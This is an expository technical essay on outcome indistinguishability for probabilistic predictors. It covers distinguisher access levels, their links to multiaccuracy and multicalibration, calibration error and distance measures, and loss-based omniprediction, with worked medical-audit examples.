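# Access levels in outcome indistinguishability: what a distinguisher may see of the predictor it judges

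## What it means for predictions to be indistinguishable from real outcomes

Outcome indistinguishability is a standard for judging algorithms that assign probabilities to single events, such as a patient surviving five years, a borrower repaying a loan, or rain falling tomorrow. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, took the idea from cryptography and complexity theory, where two things are indistinguishable if no observer with limited computing power can tell them apart. An algorithm meets the standard if no observer in a specified class can tell whether an outcome came from the real world or was drawn at random according to the algorithm's probabilities. How demanding the standard is depends on how much computing the observers can do and how much of the algorithm they may see.

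### A probability for something that happens once

Suppose a program gives a cancer patient a 70% chance of living five more years. Whether or not she survives, the outcome won't show whether the 70% was right. We could check a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times and counting, but we can't repeat this patient's five years.

The usual way to interpret the 70% is to count people like her. If the program works from two facts, say her age and the shape of her tumour's boundary, then many patients share her record, and the 70% can mean that seven in ten of them survived. Dwork and colleagues point out that this reading fails for the data that programs now use, because a record that includes genome-wide risk factors is unique. The statistician Philip Dawid describes the same difficulty in *On Individual Risk* (2014), using the example of Sam, whose life insurer wants to know his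 risk of dying within twelve months. The insurer can match Sam to other people on age, sex, smoking, drinking and exercise. But a different choice of characteristics gives a different risk, and adding details shrinks the group until only Sam is left.

Medical risk models of about equal overall quality can give the same patient very different risks, and her single outcome cannot show which model was right. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* describes a risk model built on data from 500 participants and refitted many times to random resamples of the same people. The refits were similar in overall quality. Given one patient who had the event and one who did not, a refit gave the higher risk to the first about 80% of the time, and 95% of the refits fell between 77% and 82%. Yet the risks they gave to particular people varied widely. *Prediction models developed using artificial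 intelligence* reports the same pattern for deep vein thrombosis.

One could instead suppose that each patient has a true probability that nobody knows. Dwork and colleagues do this, using "Nature" to mean whatever produces patients and their outcomes, but they assume very little about it. Nature may be deterministic, so that every true probability is 0 or 1. Records of outcomes cannot show whether it is, because each patient has only one outcome, and a predetermined outcome is recorded in the same way as a random one. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, still treats the meaning of probability as an open question in philosophy. He proposes that every probability is the output of a method, in which somebody decides which facts to record and a model turns those facts into a number. On that view, no patient has a true probability of 70%, independent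 of any method, for the program to match.

Outcome indistinguishability requires that outcomes drawn from the program's probabilities could pass for real ones. Data can bear on whether they do, and we don't need to know whether 70% is the patient's true chance. Dawid had already argued for judging a forecaster against outcomes because this requires no belief in "true probabilities".

### The definition

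An individual i is a string of d bits containing all the information the predictor receives about a patient. Nature draws individuals from some distribution and gives each a real outcome o*, which is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. The probability that o* is 1, given i, is p*(i). A predictor is a function p that maps each individual to a number p(i) between 0 and 1. The simulated outcome õ is 1 with probability p(i) and 0 otherwise.

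A distinguisher, D, is an algorithm that receives an individual with one outcome, real or simulated, and answers 0 or 1. Neither answer is the good one, and this sets distinguishers apart from the tests that forecasters pass or fail. All that matters is whether D answers 1 about equally often in the two cases. The difference between the two frequencies is the distinguisher's advantage. For a class A of distinguishers and a tolerance ε, the predictor p is outcome indistinguishable if

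| Pr[D(i, o*) = 1] − Pr[D(i, õ) = 1] | ≤ ε for every D in A.

In words: no distinguisher in the class changes its rate of answering 1 by more than ε when simulated outcomes replace real ones.

Suppose a distinguisher D answers 1 when the patient is over 80 and survived. Suppose also that a tenth of all patients are over 80, 30% of them survive, and the predictor gives each of them a 50% chance of survival. Then D answers 1 on 3% of real cases and 5% of simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.02. The predictor is wrong by twenty percentage points for patients over 80, but the advantage is only two points because they are a tenth of all patients. With a tolerance of ε = 0.05, the predictor passes this test, so ε has to be small to catch errors like this in small groups.

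There is a more useful way to write the advantage. If an outcome is 1 with probability r, then D answers 1 on individual i with probability r·D(i,1) + (1 − r)·D(i,0). Moving r from p(i) to p*(i) changes this by (p*(i) − p(i))·(D(i,1) − D(i,0)). The advantage is therefore the size of the average, over all individuals, of

(p*(i) − p(i)) · (D(i,1) − D(i,0)).

The first factor is the predictor's error on that individual. The second depends only on the distinguisher and is 1, 0 or −1. A distinguisher detects a predictor's errors only if its answers correlate with them, so a predictor can have large errors on every individual and go undetected if no distinguisher in the class has answers that correlate with those errors.

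The definition gives the distinguisher one case, whereas a real audit would cover many. Dwork and colleagues connect the two with a standard cryptographic argument. They take a distinguisher that reads m cases and replace the real outcomes with simulated ones, one case at a time. If the distinguisher's total advantage is ε, at least one of the m replacements contributes at least ε/m, and they use that replacement to build a single-case distinguisher. So a predictor that limits single-case distinguishers to an advantage of ε/m also limits m-case distinguishers to ε, provided that the single-case distinguishers may query the predictor and collect real samples beforehand. To keep the advantage on 100 cases under 0.05, the single-case tolerance has to be 0.0005.

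### Four levels of access

So far D has received only the file and the outcome. Dwork and colleagues vary this with the example of a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. As the distinguisher, the board receives historical patient files in which the five-year outcomes are either real or drawn from the program's probabilities.

- With no access, the board sees each patient's file and outcome but none of the program's predictions.
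- With sample access, it also sees the probability that the program gave to that patient.
- With predictor access, which the paper calls oracle access, it may ask the program for its probability on any patient, including made-up ones who resemble the patient at hand.
- With code access, it receives the full program and may study how the program works.

Each access level includes the one before it, because a distinguisher can ignore information it doesn't need and can run the predictor's program if given it. The two lowest levels correspond to two notions from algorithmic fairness. The lowest matches multiaccuracy, which requires average predictions to match average outcomes in every group of a collection. The next matches multicalibration, which requires this separately for each predicted value within each group.

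### Wrong about everyone, and still passing

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the definition with a deterministic Nature, where p* is 1 for half of all individuals and 0 for the other half. The predictor assigns everyone a probability of 1/2.

Whether the predictor passes depends on how easily an observer can tell the halves apart. Dawid describes a place where it rains every second day and a forecaster who always announces 50%. Here the halves are the rainy days and the dry days, and an observer can tell them apart by date. Suppose it rains on odd dates. A distinguisher that outputs 1 when the date is odd and it rained does so on half of the real days and a quarter of the simulated ones, and this advantage of 1/4 is enough for the forecaster to fail.

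Now suppose that the halves are hidden, meaning that no efficient observer given a file can guess whether its p* is 1 or 0 much better than by tossing a coin. Then the constant 1/2 passes, because any distinguisher can be turned into a guesser. The guesser runs the distinguisher on the file with outcome 1 and again with outcome 0. It guesses that p* is 1 if the distinguisher answers 1 only for outcome 1, guesses 0 if the distinguisher answers 1 only for outcome 0, and tosses a coin if the two answers match. Since every error is now +1/2 or −1/2, a line of algebra on the formula for the advantage shows that the guess is correct with probability exactly 1/2 plus or minus the distinguisher's advantage. If it is minus, reversing the guesses makes it plus. The guesser takes about two runs of the distinguisher, so an efficient distinguisher with a real advantage would give an efficient way to tell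 the halves apart, which we assumed does not exist.

The constant predictor passes at all four access levels here because more access does not help the distinguisher. The score is always 1/2, a query about any other patient also returns 1/2, and the program is a single line that returns 1/2.

It is also off by 1/2 on every individual. Outcome indistinguishability therefore does not imply that p is close to p*. Dwork and colleagues conclude that builders can have models that withstand very strong scrutiny, but also that, for the same reason, a model can be incorrect with no efficient inspection able to detect it. For the patient with the 70%, the guarantee is that observers of a certain kind cannot refute the model that produced her number, not that the number is close to her true probability.

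A predictor can differ from p* because the file lacks relevant facts, or because working out what the facts imply would take too much computation. A genome, for example, is unique to a person (identical twins aside) but does not determine whether that person will repay a loan. Dawid had handled missing facts by tying each probability to a stated body of information, so someone who believes that the world is deterministic can still say 50%. The hidden halves extend his point to computation, because each patient's file determines the outcome, but 1/2 is still the best prediction that a reader with limited computation can make. If somebody later adds an informative blood test to the files, the old predictor may well fail, and its builders will have to update it.

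### Why the class needs a limit

Efficiency is usually measured by circuit size, the number of elementary logic gates, each taking a small fixed number of bits, that a computation needs. This number does not depend on the speed of the hardware. Checking one bit of a file takes almost no gates, and comparing two d-bit files takes a number of gates proportional to d. Functions with no pattern need the most gates, because no method of computing them is much better than a table with an entry for each of the 2^d possible files, which is about 10^30 entries at d = 100. A class of distinguishers is typically all circuits with at most s gates, though Dwork and colleagues allow any class and mention decision trees and neural networks as practical choices.

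Without such a limit, the definition is too strict, as Dwork and colleagues show with subset distinguishers. For a set S of individuals, the distinguisher for S answers 1 when the individual belongs to S and the outcome is 1. Its advantage is the absolute value of the average of p* − p over the population, with non-members of S counted as 0. When the class includes every possible S, it includes the set of individuals whose probability the predictor sets too low and the set of those whose probability it sets too high. If both advantages are at most ε, the average absolute error of p is at most 2ε, so only predictors close to p* pass. In the hidden-halves example, the set of people with p* = 1 is one of the subsets, and its distinguisher tells the constant predictor 1/2 from p* with an advantage of 1/4. That distinguisher has to know who belongs to the set, which no efficient observer can work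 out.

If the class of distinguishers has no limit, p must be close to p*, which builders cannot achieve when p* is too hard for anyone to compute. Letting distinguishers see p* would have the same effect, since Dwork and colleagues found that even very simple distinguishers then force p close to p*. Such a test is also odd because nobody ever observes p*.

### The class first, the predictor afterwards

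Each guarantee in this field starts with a fixed class A of distinguishers and a tolerance ε. Then, for any Nature, there is a predictor that passes, and it may depend on A, ε and Nature. For example, when distinguishers have no access to the predictor, there is always a predictor of at most a constant times s/ε² gates that passes against every distinguisher of s gates, however complicated Nature is.

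The bound covers every distinguisher in the class, so it holds even if an adversary studies the finished predictor and picks the member that does best against it. It may fail for a distinguisher outside the class, even one that is only modestly larger. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) recounts a construction by Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan of functions that take roughly d times s gates to compute and that no circuit of s gates can predict noticeably better than chance. If such a function decides who survives, we have a concrete version of the hidden-halves Nature, and the constant prediction 1/2 passes against distinguishers of roughly s gates. But a distinguisher with d times s gates can compute the function itself and answer 1 when the outcome agrees with it. It then answers 1 on every real case and on half of the simulated ones.

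The same construction shows that a predictor cannot in general fool distinguishers much larger than itself if the sizes are fixed before Nature is chosen. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) lets the predictor's size s depend on Nature, which removes this limit. For every deterministic Nature with uniformly random individuals, there is some s and a predictor of at most s gates such that no distinguisher of up to s^100 gates gains an advantage above 1/10. Roughly, the predictor's accuracy can improve substantially only so many times as its size grows, so at some size even a huge increase would improve it little. The upper limit on s does not depend on Nature, but in the paper's illustration it is d raised to the power 10^300.

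With code access, the order needs more care, because a distinguisher must be large enough to read the program, whose length n is unknown until the program exists. Dwork and colleagues therefore choose k at the start and allow distinguishers up to (d + n)^k gates, instead of fixing the number of gates. The builder then picks the predictor under that rule, and a longer program allows larger distinguishers.

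## What the outcome alone reveals, and what the score adds

Sample access differs from no access only in that the distinguisher also sees p(i), the score the predictor gave to the patient at hand. Indistinguishability with no access is equivalent to multiaccuracy, and with sample access to multicalibration, up to a change in the tolerance. The proofs are short and show which of the predictor's errors a distinguisher can find at each level.

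### The two definitions

With no access, a distinguisher is a function D(i, o) that takes an individual and an outcome and returns 0 or 1. The predictor p passes against a class A with tolerance ε if

| Pr[D(i, o*) = 1] − Pr[D(i, õ) = 1] | ≤ ε for every D in A.

With sample access, D takes a third input, a number between 0 and 1, and the condition becomes

| Pr[D(i, o*, p(i)) = 1] − Pr[D(i, õ, p(i)) = 1] | ≤ ε for every D in A.

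The same score p(i) accompanies the real outcome and the simulated one. The distinguisher never receives p*(i), so it can't compare a true probability with a predicted one. It gains an advantage only if real and simulated outcomes relate differently to the files and scores.

The advantage is still the absolute value of the average, over patients, of the error times the difference between D's two possible answers, which is now D(i, 1, p(i)) − D(i, 0, p(i)). This difference is the distinguisher's weight on patient i. It is 1 if D answers 1 only when the patient survived, −1 if D answers 1 only when the patient died, and 0 if D's answer doesn't depend on the outcome.

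A distinguisher with no access to the predictor weights each patient's error by the patient's file alone, so the weights are fixed before anyone builds the predictor. Sample access also shows it the patient's score, and the weight can then depend on that score, so a builder who changes the score may also change the weight on that patient's error.

### No access and multiaccuracy

Multiaccuracy is defined for a collection C of possibly overlapping groups, such as patients over 80, smokers, or women with a particular mutation. A predictor is multiaccurate with tolerance α if, within every group in C, its average score differs from the average true probability by at most α. If 30% of patients over 80 survive and α is 0.05, their average score must lie between 25% and 35%. The condition does not restrict how the scores vary within the group.

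*Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) credits Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), followed by Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), with introducing multiaccuracy and multicalibration to the fairness literature. Complexity theorists already had multiaccuracy, the weaker condition, under another name. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) traces the first constructions of multiaccurate predictors to Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan's 2009 work on indistinguishability.

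Dwork and colleagues prove that no-access outcome indistinguishability and multiaccuracy can each enforce the other (Theorem 4.3 in the full version of their paper).

Suppose first that we have a collection of groups and want multiaccuracy. For each group S, take the subset distinguisher, which answers 1 when the patient is in S and survived. Its advantage is the group's share of the population times the gap between the two averages within the group:

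advantage = Pr[i in S] · | average of p* in S − average of p in S |.

Let γ be the share of the smallest group in C. If each of these distinguishers has an advantage of at most α·γ, we can divide by the group's share, which is at least γ, to get a gap of at most α in every group. The predictor is then multiaccurate with tolerance α.

Each distinguisher D in a class defines two groups of patients. S₁ contains the patients for whom D outputs 1 when given the outcome "survived", and S₀ contains those for whom D outputs 1 when given the outcome "died". For example, if D outputs 1 only for survivors over 80 and for patients under 40 who died, then S₁ is all patients over 80 and S₀ is all patients under 40. For other distinguishers, a patient may belong to both groups or to neither.

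D's weight on a patient is the indicator of S₁ minus the indicator of S₀. Its advantage is therefore at most the sum, over the two groups, of the group's share times its gap. Each share is at most 1, so if the predictor is multiaccurate for both groups with tolerance ε/2, the advantage is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

Neither translation adds much computation. The distinguisher for S checks membership in S and one further bit, and running D with the outcome set to 1 checks membership in S₁. Translating S into a distinguisher and back gives S and an empty group. The theorem covers deterministic distinguishers. A randomized distinguisher behaves like an average of deterministic ones, one for each possible result of its coin tosses, so its advantage is at most the largest of theirs.

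### Why small groups need a smaller tolerance

The factor γ appears in only one direction because multiaccuracy measures the gap inside a group regardless of the group's size, while a distinguisher's advantage shrinks with the group's share of the population, as it did for the patients over 80.

To hold the gap to 0.1 in a group with 1% of all patients, we need a tolerance of 0.001. The same tolerance applies to every other distinguisher in the class, including those for large groups for which a looser tolerance would be enough. The amount of data needed also depends on the size of the smallest group. A checker needs about a hundred members of a group to notice a gap of 0.1, and collecting that many from a group with 1% of patients takes about 10,000 records.

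Newer papers often leave out the division by group size. Casacuberta and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, replace groups with functions c(i) with values between −1 and 1, and require the average of c(i)·(o* − p(i)) to be at most δ in absolute value for every c. If c is a distinguisher's weight, this average is the distinguisher's advantage, so multiaccuracy and no-access indistinguishability become the same condition with the same tolerance. Without the division, however, small groups get less protection. With δ = 0.01, a predictor can be multiaccurate in this sense and completely wrong about 1% of patients. A tolerance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it belongs to.

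Many ordinary models are multiaccurate without anyone aiming for it. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, note that standard regression methods guarantee it for the functions they use as inputs. For example, if a logistic regression has yes-or-no inputs for "over 80" and "smoker", fitting it without a penalty makes the errors on the training records add up to zero within each group. A checker with no access who tests only these two groups on those records will find nothing wrong. The fit gives no such guarantee for smokers over 80, because errors can cancel within each group without cancelling in the overlap. The checker's chance of finding a problem therefore depends on testing groups that the builder did not include as inputs.

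### Sample access and multicalibration

Multicalibration makes the same comparison separately for each score. A predictor is multicalibrated with tolerance α if, for every group S and every score v, the average true probability among the members of S with score v is within α of v. With α = 0.05, between 65% and 75% of the smokers with a score of 70% should survive.

This requires a limited number of possible scores. If a program gives 0.7134 to one smoker and 0.7135 to another, each is alone in a slice, with no other outcomes to average. Dwork and colleagues therefore divide the range from 0 to 1 into m bins of equal width and round each score to the midpoint of its bin. With m = 10, the possible scores are 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, and rounding changes a score by at most 0.05.

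Even after rounding, a slice may hold too few people to check. The definition used here therefore exempts any slice with less than a share α/m of its group. A group has at most m slices, so the exempt ones together hold at most a share α of it. The printed definition instead divides α by the number of scores that occur in the group, which can be smaller than m, so it can exempt more slices. One step in the proof below needs α/m, and the other steps also work with it.

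The proof that sample access and multicalibration enforce each other (Theorem 4.4) follows the same plan as before. To get multicalibration from indistinguishability, take one distinguisher for each group S and each possible score u. It answers 1 when the patient is in S, has the score u and survived. Its advantage is the slice's share of the population times the slice's gap. A slice that is not exempt holds at least α/m of its group, and the group holds at least γ of the population, so the slice holds at least α·γ/m of the population. If no advantage exceeds α²·γ/m, the gap in the slice is at most

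(α²·γ/m) / (α·γ/m) = α.

One factor of α in the tolerance is the gap we allow, and the other accounts for thin slices. If the smallest group has a tenth of the population, α = 0.1, and m = 10, the tolerance has to be 0.0001. For multiaccuracy with the same groups and α, a tolerance of 0.01 is enough.

To derive indistinguishability from multicalibration, take a distinguisher D, an outcome b and a possible score u. Let S(b, u) be the group of patients on whom D would output 1 if given outcome b and score u. Membership doesn't depend on the score a patient actually receives, so we can list these groups before the predictor exists. There are 2m groups for each D.

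D's advantage is at most a sum over these 2m groups. Each contributes the share of patients who are in S(b, u) and really have the score u, times the gap in that slice. Now fix the outcome b and add up the contributions over the m scores:

- In the slices that are not exempt, every gap is at most α. The shares add up to at most 1, because each patient has only one score, so these slices contribute at most α.
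- Each exempt slice has a share below α/m. There are at most m of them and no gap exceeds 1, so they also contribute at most α. This is the step that needs the cut-off α/m.

That makes 2α for each outcome and 4α in total. A predictor that is multicalibrated for these groups with tolerance ε/4 therefore passes against D with tolerance ε.

The factor m in the first half of the proof arises because each distinguisher there examines only one score. If the predictor is slightly wrong at all ten scores, each distinguisher detects only a tenth of the error. A single distinguisher can do better by using all the scores. Within S, it answers 1 for survivors at scores that are too low and 1 for deaths at scores that are too high. Its weight then has the same sign as the average error at every score, so its advantage is the sum of the contributions from all the slices.

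Casacuberta and colleagues use this sum in their 2026 definition of multicalibration. For every group S, they weight the size of each slice's gap by the slice's share of the population and require the total to be at most δ. This total equals the largest advantage among distinguishers that answer 0 outside S and, within S, answer 1 on exactly one outcome, chosen according to the score. If the class contains all such distinguishers, multicalibration and sample-access indistinguishability have the same tolerance.

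Such a definition has to add up the gaps across all the slices. Dwork and colleagues warn against weighting each slice by its share of the population and then testing the slices one at a time, because a predictor can then pass by giving everyone one of 1/α scores at random. With α = 0.1, each slice holds about a tenth of the people or less, so even a gap of 1 contributes only about 0.1. Suppose that half of all patients survive and the ten random scores run from 0.05 to 0.95. The contributions then add up to 0.25, which is more than α, so the predictor fails.

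### A predictor that is always certain

An example from Dwork and colleagues shows how much the two levels can differ. Every patient has a true probability of exactly 1/2. The predictor gives each patient a score of 0 or 1, which the builder set by tossing a coin once for each possible file and recording the result.

The advantage of a distinguisher with no access is the absolute value of the average of its weight times +1/2 or −1/2. Coin tosses independent of the distinguisher determine the signs, so the positive and negative terms almost cancel. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, the chance that a given distinguisher has an advantage above ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²N) when there are N equally likely files.

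For 100-bit files, N is about 10^30. With ε = 0.01, the chance that any one distinguisher has an advantage above ε is below e^(−10^26). There are fewer than e^(10^22) different circuits with 10^20 gates, so almost certainly none of them has an advantage above 0.01.

A builder can replace the table of 10^30 coin tosses, which nobody could store, with one of the hard-to-predict functions of Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan. The resulting predictor will pass against no-access distinguishers of roughly s gates. A simple rule, such as a score of 1 for every odd record number, would fail as the rain forecaster did, because a distinguisher can check the record number too.

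The predictor passes against circuits of 10^20 gates with no access, but it fails against a single gate with sample access. Suppose D answers 1 when the outcome and the score disagree. A simulated outcome is 1 with probability p(i), which here is 0 or 1, so it always agrees with the score and D never answers 1. A real outcome is a fair coin toss, so it disagrees with the score half the time. D's advantage is therefore 1/2, and it needs only one gate to compare the two bits.

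This reverses the hidden-halves example, in which Nature was deterministic and the predictor assigned 1/2 to everyone. In both examples the predictor is wrong by 1/2 on every individual. The error is hard to detect in the hidden-halves example because everyone has the same score, which doesn't show whether it is too high or too low. Here the score reveals the direction of the error, since a score of 1 is always too high and a score of 0 is always too low.

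If a distinguisher with no access could recognise the patients with a score of 1, it could answer 1 for the survivors among them and have an advantage of 1/4. If it could compute p(i), it could compare the score with the outcome and have the same advantage of 1/2 as with sample access. So the score adds nothing for distinguishers that can compute the predictor themselves. But a predictor that passes can be larger than the distinguishers in the class, and sample access then gives them a score they could not compute.

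### When the score is less useful than one fact in the file

In the example with fair coins, no predictor could have told the patients apart. Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) show that a multiaccurate predictor can be just as uninformative even when the outcomes are fairly predictable. Their proof uses majority and parity functions, but an example with 200 patients also shows the effect. Half of the patients carry a genetic marker, and the predictor gives each patient a score of 0 or 1.

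| | Score 1, survived | Score 1, died | Score 0, survived | Score 0, died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the marker | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 without the marker | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Among those with the marker, 75 survive and the average score is 75%. Among those without it, 25 survive and the average score is 25%. The predictor is therefore perfectly multiaccurate for carriers, for non-carriers and for all patients together. But 50 of the 100 patients with a score of 1 survive, the same number as among the 100 with a score of 0. A doctor who guesses from the marker alone is right about 150 of the 200 patients, while one who has only the score can do no better than a coin toss.

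Under a standard assumption from cryptography, the same paper extends this to any reasonable class of functions. But it proves that no-access indistinguishability rules out the worst cases when the class contains a good enough rule.

Suppose some rule in the class predicts real outcomes correctly 90% of the time. A distinguisher with no access to the predictor can answer 1 when the outcome agrees with the rule. If the predictor passes with negligible tolerance, outcomes simulated from its scores must also agree with the rule 90% of the time. A real and a simulated outcome for the same patient can differ only if at least one of them departs from the rule, which happens at most 20% of the time, so they match at least 80% of the time. For a rule that is right 75% of the time, the same calculation guarantees a match only 50% of the time, and the table shows that the match rate can be that low.

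With sample access, the disagreement distinguisher answers 1 on half of the real cases in the table and on none of the simulated ones.

### What a checker can object to

With no access to the predictor, the medical board auditing the five-year survival program can object that too many or too few patients of a certain kind survive in the simulated records. It can test any kind of patient it can recognise from the file, and it can combine several kinds in one test, as in the example with the over-80s and the under-40s.

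A board that sees patients' files and outcomes but not their scores cannot object to how the program ranks patients within a group. Suppose the program gives smokers the right average score, but the differences between their scores are unrelated to their prospects. Unless the board can work out from the files who received which score, its records of smokers will look right. If the hospital offers a treatment to everyone with a score below 30%, it may treat the right number of smokers but choose the wrong ones.

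With sample access, the board can object that only half of the smokers with a score of 70% survived. Patients and doctors care about this kind of complaint because they act on the score they see. Checking for it also takes more data. If a group makes up 1% of patients and its members are spread evenly over ten scores, the board needs about 100,000 records to find a hundred members at each score, compared with 10,000 to find a hundred in the whole group. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* concentrates on no access partly because learning a predictor that passes can take far fewer samples at that level.

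More access does not make up for a poor choice of groups. If the program gives all 200 patients in the table a score of 50%, the scores are perfectly calibrated for the population as a whole. A board that receives the scores but ignores the files has no objection. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) treats such distinguishers as a special case of sample access. A board with no access, which knows only the marker and the outcome, objects because 75% of carriers survive but only 50% do in the simulated records. With the 0-or-1 scores from the table, only the board that ignores the files objects.

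A board with sample access that also reads the files and knows about the marker can object to both programs. But it can't object to a score that is too coarse if no group in its class separates the patients who share that score. For example, patients with a 95% chance and patients with a 5% chance may all have a score of 50% if the board can't tell them apart from their files.

With sample access, the board sees scores only for the patients in its records. If a woman with a three-centimetre tumour has a score of 40%, the board can check whether about 40% of patients like her with that score survive. It can't find out what score the program would have given her if the tumour had been two centimetres.

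## Distinguishers that see only part of the case or the score

With sample access, the medical board sees each patient's file, score and outcome together. Most calibration measurements use less. In *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) call it prediction-only access when a checker sees scores and outcomes but no files, and they know of no earlier calibration measure that needs more. Other checks use the files and the scores but never combine them, or combine them only in limited ways.

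### Scores and outcomes without the files

A distinguisher with prediction-only access gives the same weight to all patients with the same score. The most powerful one again matches its weight to the sign of the error at each score, so its advantage is the average, over all patients, of

| share of survivors among patients with this score − the score |.

This quantity is the expected calibration error, the standard measure of calibration in machine learning. If it is zero, the predictor is perfectly calibrated, so that, for example, exactly 70% of the patients with a score of 70% survive. A predictor passes against every prediction-only distinguisher with tolerance ε if and only if its expected calibration error is at most ε.

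Prediction-only access is neither stronger nor weaker than no access. The coin-tossed scores of 0 and 1 pass with no access but fail here. In the marker example, a score of 50% for everyone passes here but fails with no access. Without files, the board can't tell some very different programs apart. Suppose that every patient has a 50% chance and that half of them are women. One program gives women a score of 1 and men a score of 0, and another does the reverse. The two scores differ by 1 for every patient, but the joint distribution of score and outcome is the same for both programs.

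The expected calibration error also has the defect that a tiny change in the scores can make it jump, because the distinguisher may use the score in any way. Suppose that half of the patients are certain to survive, the others are certain to die, and the program gives everyone a 50% chance of survival. The program is perfectly calibrated. Now change the scores to 50.1% for the survivors and 49.9% for the others. The program has become slightly better, but its expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.499, because the distinguisher can now tell from the score who survives.

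Sorting the scores into bins of equal width doesn't solve this. With an odd number of bins, both scores fall in the middle bin and their errors cancel, but an even number puts a boundary at 50%, and the measured error is again almost 0.5.

### How far a program is from calibrated

Błasiok and colleagues propose a different quantity, the distance to calibration: the smallest average change in the scores that would make the predictor perfectly calibrated. In the example it is at most 0.001. But scores and outcomes alone don't determine this distance, as two hospitals with 1,000 patients each can show. It is the same construction as in their proof, with numbers filled in:

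| | 500 patients with score 40% | 500 patients with score 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 400 have a 50% chance, 100 are certain to survive | 400 have a 50% chance, 100 are certain to die |
| Hospital B | all have a 60% chance | all have a 40% chance |

At both hospitals, 60% of the patients with the lower score survive, compared with 40% of those with the higher score. At hospital A, swapping the scores of the 100 patients certain to survive and the 100 certain to die is enough to fix the scores. The swap changes 200 scores by 0.2 each, or 0.04 on average over all patients. At hospital B, the files contain no further information about survival, so the smallest repair is to give everyone 50%, which changes scores by 0.1 on average.

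If the scores are 1/2 − α and 1/2 + α instead, one hospital's distance is at most 4α² and the other's is exactly α. (The printed proof has 2α², but its group sizes give 4α², and the argument works with either.) With α = 0.01, the distances are at most 0.0004 and exactly 0.01. A measure that uses only scores and outcomes must give both hospitals the same value, so at best it can determine the distance up to a quadratic gap.

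Several measures achieve this. The simplest adds the width of the bins to the binned error, and the sum is never below the true distance. With ten equal bins and a binned error of 0.02, the distance is at most 0.12. With the best choice of bins, the sum is also at most four times the square root of the distance.

Smooth calibration error instead limits the distinguisher's weight, which must lie between −1 and 1 and may change by no more than the score does. Two scores that differ by 0.002 therefore have almost the same weight, and in the example with 49.9% and 50.1%, the largest advantage drops from 0.499 to about 0.0005. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the smooth error is within a factor of two of the smallest distance from calibration that the scores and outcomes allow. Estimating the smooth error to within ε takes only a number of records proportional to 1/ε², however many different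 scores the program gives. The largest distance they allow is harder to estimate. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) proves that estimating it to better than a quadratic factor takes a number of records that depends on how many different scores there are.

A board that gets the files back can tell hospital A from hospital B, but calibration distance is still hard to compute in general. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, gives an efficient exact method for when all files are equally common and each file determines its outcome. If either condition fails, exact computation is NP-hard, even when the whole distribution is known. The distance can still be approximated within a fixed tolerance in polynomial time.

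The number of records a board needs grows at least with the square root of the number of possible files, even if the board can also query the program. For 100-bit files, that is about 10^15 records. Qiao also shows that a number of records proportional to 1/ε³ is enough to keep the measured distance from exceeding the true distance by more than ε. A large measured distance is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, but a small one may only mean that the board has seen too few patients.

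### Calibrated overall and accurate for each group

A checker could run a prediction-only check and a no-access check separately. A predictor that passes both is calibrated over the whole population and has the right average score in every group in a given collection. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* introduced this combination as calibrated multiaccuracy.

Requiring overall calibration as well as multiaccuracy rules out the earlier failure, in which a multiaccurate score was less useful than the marker. If a program is multiaccurate for carriers and non-carriers and calibrated overall, and guessing survival from the marker is right for 75% of patients, then guessing whichever outcome the program rates as more likely is right for at least 75%.

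1. The marker's guess involves only the file and the outcome, so multiaccuracy makes it right for 75% of simulated outcomes too.
2. In the simulated records, every score is the true probability. No guess can then be right more often than predicting survival when the score is above 50% and death when it is below, so this guess is right for at least 75% of simulated outcomes.
3. The score's guess involves only the score and the outcome, so calibration makes it right for at least 75% of real patients.

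Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) find a similar gain in complexity theory. When every rule in a class makes some errors, there is a part of the population, called a hardcore measure, on which no rule in the class does noticeably better than a coin toss. Multiaccuracy gives a hardcore measure of half the best possible size, and a weighted form of calibrated multiaccuracy gives one of the best possible size.

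The three-step argument also covers decisions where some errors are worse than others. Suppose a hospital counts an unnecessary operation as a loss of 1 and a missed one as a loss of 5. For each rule in a class, such as "operate on carriers", a distinguisher can report the rule's loss on a patient minus the loss from acting optimally on her score. The paper calls indistinguishability against these distinguishers loss outcome indistinguishability. Each distinguisher reads the file and the score together, but its average report is the rule's average loss, which depends only on files and outcomes, minus the average loss from acting on the score, which depends only on scores and outcomes. If neither average changes much when simulated outcomes replace real ones, the average loss from acting on the score is at most slightly higher than that of the best rule in the class. An omnipredictor is a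 single predictor that achieves this for a whole family of losses.

How much multiaccuracy this takes depends on the rules and the losses:

- For rules that answer yes or no, calibrated multiaccuracy for the rules themselves is enough for every loss function with bounded values.
- For rules that output a number, it is enough for the losses used in generalised linear models, a family that includes linear regression.
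- For a loss that grows with the fourth power of the error, the predictor also has to be multiaccurate for the squares and cubes of each rule's output. Full multicalibration for the rules alone does not guarantee loss outcome indistinguishability here, although it does guarantee good decisions.

Casacuberta and colleagues (2026) prove that loss outcome indistinguishability in turn requires a form of calibrated multiaccuracy. Their proof compares decisions based on the score with a neutral action, whose loss is the same whatever the outcome. Because the neutral action's loss is identical in real and simulated records, the comparison isolates the loss from the score-based decisions. If the loss distinguishers have advantage at most α, those that use only scores and outcomes also have advantage at most α, and those that use only files and outcomes have advantage at most 2α.

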